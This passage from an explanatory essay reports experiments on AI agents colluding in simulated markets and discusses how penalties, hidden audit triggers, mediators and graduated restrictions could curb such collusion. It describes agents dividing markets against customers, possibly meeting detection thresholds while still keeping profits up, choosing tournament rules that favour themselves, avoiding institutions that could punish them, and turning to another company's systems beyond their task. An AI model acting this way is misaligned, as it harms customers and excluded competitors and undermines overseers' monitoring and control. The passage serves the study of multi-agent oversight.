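| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties reduced the average collusion rating for all six pairs. The written ban had little effect overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (an average rating of 3.60) than without it (2.93). This suggests that telling each member what not to do may not be enough to keep a group's aims narrow.

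The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Total profit fell by about 16% compared with no rules, partly because of the fines. Some of that loss is intended, since profits from collusion come from customers. But discouraging firms from specialising could also raise costs if one makes chairs more cheaply and the other makes tables more cheaply.

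A more serious limitation is that the program that detected collusion and the researchers who rated it both looked at how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The experiment therefore shows that the firms did less of what the system measured, but they may have found other ways to keep profits up. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that agents could learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing properly.

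Tomašev and colleagues would make this harder by keeping the exact triggers hidden and changing them, as financial auditors do. Pierucci and colleagues' approach depends on openness, because agents can't respond to penalties they don't know about. Authorities could combine the two ideas by publishing what is forbidden and what the penalties are, but not exactly when or how they will check.

Penalties mainly weaken links through prices and other market signals. They work less well against a group that already has a broad goal. An orchestrator that wanted to dominate the furniture trade might accept years of fines to do so, and the formula would underestimate the penalty needed to deter it. The rules also have to specify harmful patterns in advance, which is easier for market division than for an aim nobody has thought of.

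### Who enforces the rules?

The experiment also relied on a program that enforced the rules faithfully. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that other tests of institutions for AI agents also assume faithful enforcement. In a real market, a company, a public body or another AI system would enforce the rules, and it could make mistakes or favour one side.

Agents may not choose fair institutions for themselves. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents agreed to settle a dispute with a performance tournament. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself. In other tests, models that reason at length often avoided joining an institution that could punish them, while still benefiting from others' cooperation.

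Prevention may work better than punishment. In one simulated market with 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly penalties or a court that checked complaints against public records. A mediator is useful for trades, where both sides have agreed what they owe. It would not help the shopkeepers whom the retailer's agents drive out of business, because those shopkeepers are not part of the agents' deals.

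### Restricting a group only when it shows warning signs

Designers could leave useful channels open at first and close them if a group starts to cause concern. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties that reduce an agent's abilities, such as cutting off its access to communication channels, shared memory or particular tools. The penalties could become stricter with repeated violations or stronger evidence, ending with exclusion from the network.

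This would reduce usefulness less than Drexler's permanent limits, but someone would have to tell harmful collusion from helpful cooperation, which the same paper highlights as an open problem. Close coordination is not a reliable sign of harmful collusion. The sepsis teams became safer when one coder took responsibility for the whole program, which also made them more like a single agent. A monitor that broke up every closely coordinated team would undo that improvement.

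A better reason to step in would be that a group had begun acting outside its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned to another company's systems. The response would also have to be quick, because dozens of those agents were exchanging messages within three hours of the first request for help.
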